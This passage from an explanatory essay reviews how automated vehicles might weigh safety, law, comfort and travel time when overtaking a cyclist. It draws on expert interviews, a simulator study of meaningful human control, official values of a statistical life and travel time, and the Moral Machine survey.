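Here x is a state of the world, Aᵢ is an attribute such as physical harm, uᵢ converts the attribute into a utility, and wᵢ is its weight. Gros and colleagues took their first list from medical ethics and moral psychology. They then showed traffic scenarios to 100 people on a university campus, all aged between 18 and 34, who rated the relevance of each attribute from 1 to 5. Some scenarios were critical, with lives at stake, and others were ordinary driving. Average ratings for six of the attributes were:

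| Attribute | Critical | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the vehicle's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Avoiding damage to the vehicle | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status of those affected | 1.86 | 1.63 |

The first four differed clearly between the two kinds of scenario, so Gros and colleagues suggest that the weights may have to change with the level of danger. This would make the goal function more sensitive to context, but somebody would have to decide when a situation becomes critical. Overtaking a cyclist can start as ordinary driving and become critical within a second if the cyclist swerves.

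Participants could also add attributes, which led the researchers to include environmental harm and energy efficiency. The participants split 51 to 49 on whether the original list completely described how the vehicle should decide, even though they were a small group of young people from one campus.

The ratings show that people consider an attribute relevant, but they are not weights. In ordinary driving, avoiding damage to the vehicle scored 3.80 and avoiding physical harm scored 3.91, which does not mean that a scratched door matters almost as much as an injured cyclist. Each score is the attribute's highest average across the scenarios designed to test it, so the two scores may come from different situations. This is a sensible way to meet the study's aim of finding out whether an attribute ever matters, but it does not measure how much of one attribute people would give up for another.

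The attributes also overlap. A child may count for more because she is vulnerable, because her death would devastate her family, or because she has lived less of her life. If an engineer gives each of these reasons a weight and adds the weights, the child's age may count three times. Gros and colleagues leave the final choice of attributes to the legislator.

On the road with the double line, the four designs would need different decisions from people before the car could choose:

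| Design | What somebody must supply | When the car stays behind the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for three people | A formula and a weight for each person | When the policymaker's weight is high enough |
| Rulebook | An order of priority | When the line ranks above progress, however long the delay |
| Risk planner | A maximum risk, and weights for the principles, comfort and mobility | When passing exceeds the maximum risk or costs more overall than waiting; the cost has no term for the line itself |
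| Ethical goal function | A list of attributes, with a utility function and a weight for each | When following has the higher total, which may depend on whether the situation is critical |

### Work from 2026

Members of two of these groups completed dissertations in 2026. Suryana defended his at Delft on 10 June. One of the propositions accompanying it is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control", which agrees with Calvert and Mecacci's view that MHC has no maximum.

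Gros (2026), in *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, combined ethical goal functions with discrete choice modelling, which uses people's choices between options to estimate how much they value different things. She also kept a feedback loop, in which people revise the model as new data arrive and values change. Choices between complete options can reveal trade-offs that separate ratings of relevance cannot, if people choose consistently enough.

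## Where the numbers could come from: asking and observing people

The people who built these models have mostly chosen the weights themselves. An engineer who wants better evidence of how to weigh a cyclist's safety against a passenger's time could interview experts, observe drivers in a simulator, look up the prices that governments already use, or survey millions of people online. Researchers have done all of these things, but seldom to answer that question.

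### Eighteen experts

Suryana and colleagues found expert interviewees through their own professional contacts, checked candidates' publication records, and asked the first participants to recommend others. About half of the thirty-five people they invited agreed to take part, twelve from academia and six from industry. The participants they list came from four countries: seven from the Netherlands, six from the United States, four from Britain and one from Israel. They describe the sample as coming from seven countries, but that is the number of countries to which they sent invitations.

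The interviews began with open questions about what a vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and which moral aspects matter. The researchers split the answers into statements and looked in each for a recommended behaviour, such as slowing down near pedestrians, and the reason behind it. If an expert gave no reason, the researchers could infer one from the context. They coded the interviews independently and settled their differences by discussion. This is a common way to analyse interviews, but it means that some of the reasons on the list are partly the researchers' own interpretation.

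Five of the thirteen categories come from one expert each, and only three experts supplied those five. Only one expert, for example, mentioned the environment. A study of the range of reasons can reasonably include a point that only one person made. But we can't infer a category's weight from the number of experts who mentioned it, and a nineteenth interview might have added another category.

The experts then watched a video of a car behind a cyclist who was riding at half its speed. The opposite lane was empty, but solid double yellow lines prohibited crossing into it. The passenger had an important meeting. Suryana and colleagues asked what everyone in the scene *would* do next. Those who expected the car to follow the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Several others expected the human driver to take over and pass.

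Some experts also volunteered what the car *should* do. At least six thought it should overtake. Only one, the sole expert on the legal aspects of AVs, thought it should stay behind. Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from all these answers. Safety always comes first. The car may act pragmatically when strictly obeying the law would sacrifice comfort, efficiency or the environment, as long as it fully maintains safety. Obeying the law remains the default, and any departure from it needs a justification and firm limits.

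The priority of safety is plausible, but the video hardly tested it. The opposite lane was empty, so nobody had to say how much extra risk they would accept to save a minute. The experts also disagreed about what safety required. One wanted the car to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another thought that a slow car would disrupt traffic and create other risks. Resolving that disagreement requires an estimate of which option is more dangerous, even if everyone agrees that safety comes first.

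The evidence for treating the law flexibly is weaker, because it comes from experts who offered their opinions on this unprompted. Those who only gave predictions may have agreed with the lawyer. The tally also depends on who was invited, and a panel with six lawyers might have leaned the other way.

Suryana and colleagues did not interview anyone as a cyclist, passenger, resident, police officer or legislator. Some of the experts surely cycle to work, especially in the Netherlands, but they took part as specialists. For future studies, the researchers suggest involving regulators, insurers and urban planners, and running tests with users and developers, but they do not mention cyclists.

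A later part of the questionnaire came closer to the weights a model needs. The experts ranked the passenger, the cyclist and the policymaker by importance, and also ranked three manoeuvres. They then imagined themselves as each of the three people and rated, from 0 to 100, how much the car considered that person's intention at seven moments of a pass. Suryana and colleagues left these answers for future work. The questionnaire's wording may have influenced the answers. For instance, the experts read that a car staying behind the cyclist ignores the passenger's wish to arrive on time. The same sentence also appears, apparently by mistake, in the description of a car that crosses into the opposite lane to overtake.

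### Twenty-four drivers in a simulator

Interviews can reveal reasons, but MHC also concerns what happens between a person and a machine while the vehicle is moving. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) studied this with twenty-four drivers aged 23 to 36, all from the student and research community at Delft. Each driver wore a virtual-reality headset and held a force-feedback steering wheel. The simulated car kept to 50 km/h automatically, so the driver could only steer. In each run of about 100 seconds, the car had to overtake nine slower vehicles on a two-way road with oncoming traffic.

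In every automated run, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the rider. It would have hit the motorcyclist if the driver had not intervened. The researchers compared two ways of sharing the steering:

- Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver feels the automation's force.
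- Under traded control, only one of them steers. A push above a small threshold gives the driver full control, and the automation gradually returns once the driver has pushed less than that for more than a second.

Each driver completed one manual run and then four runs in each mode, in random order. After each automated run, the driver rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Two concerned safety and trust. George and colleagues derived the other five from three of the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had proposed for systems under MHC: people and machine have compatible representations of each other and the situation, a person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system, and the machine's actions can be linked to someone who is aware of being responsible. The ratings did not cover the fourth property, the moral operational design domain,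 because it was the same in both modes.

The researchers also recorded how the drivers steered, and predicted in advance how fifteen pairs of measurements and ratings would be related:

| Rating | Property it belongs to | Predictions | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient control" | Ability and authority | 5 | 0 |
| "AV understood me" | Compatible representations | 2 | 1 |
| "I understood AV" | Compatible representations | 2 | 0 |
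| "Working together" | Compatible representations | 4 | 0 |
| "Responsible" | Link to a responsible person | 2 | 0 |

The confirmed prediction was about conflict in steering torque, which occurs when the driver and the automation turn the wheel in opposite directions. Ratings of "AV understood me" were lower when there was more conflict (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). The p-value means that if the two were unrelated, a result at least this strong would occur in about one study in a thousand.

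Thirteen predictions had no statistically significant support. The remaining one failed unexpectedly, because drivers who reacted more slowly to the car's mistake gave higher ratings of "sufficient control" (slope 0.24, p = 0.01). This might be a coincidence. With fifteen tests and the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce an average of about three significant results in every four such studies. A strict correction divides the threshold by fifteen, which gives 0.0033. The result about conflict still passes, but the one about reaction time doesn't. But twenty-four drivers are too few to show that the other thirteen relations don't exist.

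If the result about reaction time is real, one possible explanation is that drivers who feel in control become complacent and react late. George and colleagues considered this, but thought a comparison of the two modes contradicted it, because shared control came with both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. However, their statistical model already accounts for the difference between the modes, so the slope describes differences among runs in the same mode, where complacency could still play a part. Their alternative explanation is that a driver who reacts late has to make a larger correction, which feels more like being in control than a small one does.

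On either explanation, the rating would be a poor basis for an MHC score. A formula that included the slope would give drivers a higher control score the later they steered away from the motorcyclist. The control ratings also had no detectable relation to how close the car came to a collision.

The rating of "AV understood me" has a similar weakness. The simulated car followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance and never adapted to drivers' intentions. George and colleagues conclude that carefully tuned steering can make drivers feel understood by a car that does not respond to them. A manufacturer could therefore raise this rating by softening the steering without improving tracking, even if the car still headed for the motorcyclist.

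How much control a driver feels can differ from how much she has, because control depends partly on what she could do in situations that never arise. If a trip goes smoothly, she doesn't find out whether she could have stopped the car from making a mistake. She judges her control by the resistance of the wheel and whether the car goes where she expected.

Some parts of MHC exist in people's minds, though, and asking people is a sensible way to study them. Tracing requires somebody to be aware of their responsibility, and the drivers gave fairly high ratings for "responsible" in both modes. The researchers had told them beforehand that the automation might fail and that they would have to intervene. George and colleagues worried that this warning was apparently enough for drivers to accept responsibility, even though the system might limit their ability to prevent a crash. The property proposed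 by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues requires responsibility to match ability, so a high rating could be a bad sign if the driver can do little.

The comparison between the two modes was more successful, confirming four of eight predictions. Drivers reacted sooner, used a lower maximum force, kept a longer time to collision and intervened more often under shared control than under traded control. Two of these results are hard to interpret because the researchers identified reactions and interventions differently in each mode. Under shared control, an intervention began when the driver and the automation pushed against each other, whereas under traded control it began when the driver pushed hard enough to take over.

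George and colleagues present their results as a first test of a method, and they say that perceived MHC does not show that a system meets the conditions for MHC. They also studied only the driver, so the ratings leave out the reasons of the motorcyclist, who would suffer most if the driver failed to intervene.

### What governments pay for a life and an hour

Neither of these studies shows how much safety is worth a minute's delay. Transport economists have estimated this for decades, because governments have to decide whether a safer junction justifies its cost. Safety and a short trip, the two reasons in Calvert and Mecacci's model, both have official monetary values.

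For safety, the price is called the value of a statistical life. It comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, so nobody has to put a price on a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their risk by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

That example matches the current American figure. The 2026 update of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025 and $13.7 million for 2024. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* values an hour of travel at a percentage of hourly income that depends on the kind of trip. California's transport department, Caltrans, lists the federal value for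 local personal travel as $21.80 per person per hour in 2024 dollars.

At the 2024 prices, one statistical life is worth about 628,000 hours of travel, or roughly 72 years. Suppose a car with one passenger can either pass a cyclist now or wait thirty seconds for a wider gap. The thirty seconds are worth about 18 cents, so passing now is worthwhile only if it raises the cyclist's risk of death by less than about one in 75 million.

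A risk that small is hard to picture, but the same calculation works for a whole city. If automated cars overtake cyclists ten million times a year, waiting an extra thirty seconds each time would add about 83,000 hours of travel a year, worth $1.8 million. A rule requiring this wait would pay for itself if it prevented one death every seven and a half years. Injuries also have official values, and counting them would strengthen the case for waiting.

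An engineer could use these prices to calculate how many hours are equivalent to one death. She would still need to know how much a narrower gap raises the risk of death, and she can't get that from the 2020 safety formula, because its values are not probabilities. Geisslinger and colleagues' risk model, which they fitted to crash records, is a better starting point.

The prices would also change the structure of the 2020 model, in which the car accepts smaller gaps the longer it has waited. At a constant price per hour, another thirty seconds costs 18 cents whether the car has just arrived or has already waited a minute, and the minute already lost can't be recovered. The required level of safety should therefore stay the same throughout, unless new information changes how much longer the car is expected to wait. To justify accepting smaller gaps over time, a modeller would need evidence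 that each further second of waiting is worse than the last. Economists have also debated whether a few seconds are worth less per hour than a long delay, because people can do little with them.

### Objections to the prices

Official figures for the value of a statistical life are inexact. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008) set the value at $5.8 million, up from $2.5 million in 1993. The department also told analysts to repeat their calculations with $3.2 million and $8.4 million. Its *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013) set the value at $9.1 million after a new review of the research. An engineer could likewise check whether the car's choice stays the same across a range of dollar values.

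Much of what matters to a cyclist has no agreed price. In its *Benefit-Cost Analysis Guidance for Discretionary Grant Programs* (2022), the U.S. Department of Transportation asked grant applicants to use its own values for deaths, injuries and time, and to discuss in words any effect they could neither price nor quantify. Officials comparing two bridges can take such a discussion into account, but a car that decides ten times a second whether to pass a cyclist can't. The cyclist's fright would therefore not affect the car's decision unless somebody put a number on it.

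A more serious objection is that the value of a statistical life reflects what people will pay to make *themselves* safer, but the person who benefits from a risk may not be the one who bears it. When a car squeezes past a cyclist to save its passenger time, the cyclist takes the risk. Someone who would accept a small risk in return for 18 cents has not agreed to let a stranger impose it on her without paying her. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis can answer that most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes cyclists, so the gains and losses even out over time. This answer is weaker in a city where few drivers cycle than in Amsterdam, where many do.

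People may also give different answers in different roles. In 2017 the Dutch researchers Niek Mouter, Sander van Cranenburgh and Bert van Wee asked participants to trade travel time against traffic deaths, either as drivers choosing a route for themselves or as citizens advising the government on a road. Participants gave considerably more weight to safety as citizens than as drivers.

Citizens' answers need not be less honest than drivers', even though it is easy to recommend safety when other people will sit in the traffic. On a single trip, a driver's own risk is close to zero on either road, and he may think that his skill makes it smaller still. A citizen considers everyone's trips together and sees that more people will die on one road than on the other. Citizens may also believe that a government has a duty to protect people which a driver choosing a route does not have.

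Automated driving involves both roles. A passenger buys the car or the ride as a consumer, but choosing how the software should drive is more like a citizen's decision, because the same policy applies in millions of encounters with people who bought nothing. In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported that people approved of automated cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect them. A manufacturer would therefore get different weights from sales data than from a survey about public policy.

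### Millions of answers about crashes

The largest survey of what people want from automated vehicles is the Moral Machine, a website whose results Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors chose between two outcomes for a self-driving car that could not stop, such as hitting an elderly pedestrian or swerving and killing a child. The site collected nearly forty million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The researchers varied who was in danger to estimate how much a feature such as age changed the chance that visitors would spare someone. Across the world, visitors tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

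The strength of these preferences varied between cultures. Awad and colleagues sorted countries into three broad clusters, and the preference for the young was much weaker in the cluster that included many Asian countries. Participants from countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. If attitudes to other traffic rules vary in the same way, a single worldwide weight for obeying the law would misrepresent people's views in many countries. National averages would have the same problem on a smaller scale, because people within a country also disagree.

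Forty million answers make random error very small, but they don't remove the bias that comes from who chose to visit the site. Visitors needed internet access and an interest in the subject, and many were young, educated men. A random sample of two thousand people could be a better guide to what people in a country think.

The answers also depended on the options offered. The site made visitors choose whom to spare and did not let them answer that the car should ignore age or sex. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added such an option in a 2020 study, most participants wanted automated vehicles to treat people equally. An engineer who took a weight for age from the original site might therefore program a distinction that its visitors would have rejected if given the option.

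Other critics question whether such dilemmas tell us much about driving. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids pointed out that people who discuss trolley problems know exactly what each choice will cause and set aside legal responsibility, whereas the designers of a real car have to deal with uncertain risks and answer for the results. Johannes Himmelreich argued for studying ordinary situations instead, such as a crossing with a poor view. Suryana and colleagues agree, and also cite Geoff Keeling as a critic of trolley problems. But Keeling's article, *Why trolley problems matter for the ethics of automated vehicles*, defends them.

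Keeling's position has some merit, because a simplified dilemma can isolate one consideration, as an experiment does, and help people work out whether it should matter. Trade-offs in ordinary driving also affect who dies, though only on average. A car that gives cyclists slightly less room will, over millions of passes, eventually kill somebody who would otherwise have lived. But a survey about deaths that are certain can't supply the weight for a small risk, because people may not weigh a tiny chance of death in proportion to its probability. Such a survey is even less useful for comparing a cyclist's discomfort with a passenger's delay.

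### From what people prefer to what ought to count

Suppose researchers overcame all these problems and found that 70% of a country's adults were happy for automated cars to pass cyclists with 80 centimetres to spare. A manufacturer would then know what most people accept, but it might still be wrong to drive that way.

One reason for doubt is that people can be misinformed. The 70% might think that a pass at 80 centimetres is safer than it is. They might also be mostly drivers, whose preference puts other people at risk rather than themselves. Some preferences are unjust even when well informed, such as a wish to give less room to cyclists from an unpopular minority. More generally, as David Hume observed, facts about what is the case don't by themselves imply what ought to be the case. If Veluwenkamp is right that MHC requires normative reasons, facts about people's preferences can't by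 themselves establish what those reasons are.

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government ruled out any distinction by age, sex or other personal features in unavoidable accidents. This conflicts with one of the clearest results from the Moral Machine website, whose visitors tended to spare the young. The commission's members thought equal treatment was a matter of principle, so a larger survey would have given them no reason to change their minds.

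There are also good reasons to rely on people's preferences. Somebody has to choose the numbers, and the preferences of engineers and ethicists may be no better than anyone else's. Ethicists also disagree with one another, so a manufacturer can't simply defer to them. People who have to live with a risk should have a say in it, even if they can't justify their view. And a policy that the public rejects may not work. Several experts in the Delft interviews expected a driver stuck behind the cyclist to take the wheel and pass, which no weighting in the software would prevent.

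Surveys are well suited to questions of comfort, where people's preferences are most of what there is to know. If a cyclist hates having a car close behind her, that is already a reason for the car to keep back, and she doesn't need to justify her dislike. Surveys are less suited to deciding how much danger one person may impose on another to save time, because the answer depends on what people owe each other as well as what they want.

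Some scholars have proposed ways to improve preferences before counting them. The economist John Harsanyi wanted to count only the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, and to exclude hostile preferences, such as those based on malice or envy. Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane suggest comparing public attitudes with several ethical theories and revising each in light of the others, which they call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. On these views, survey results are evidence that people may overrule for good reasons.

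One objection is that deciding which preferences to exclude requires the moral judgement that the survey was supposed to provide. A defender can reply that only modest judgement is needed, because almost everyone can agree to correct mistakes about braking distances and to ignore malice. But a commuter and a cyclist who are both well informed and free of malice may still want different passing distances.

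At that point a community can vote or leave the choice to its legislature. Either process gives the chosen distance an authority that an engineer's guess or a questionnaire average lacks, though the distance may still be wrong, and a majority of drivers could outvote the cyclists. If a legislature sets it at 1.5 metres after hearing both sides, people who wanted one metre or two have a reason to accept it, and a manufacturer has a reason to program it, even if no survey would have produced that number.
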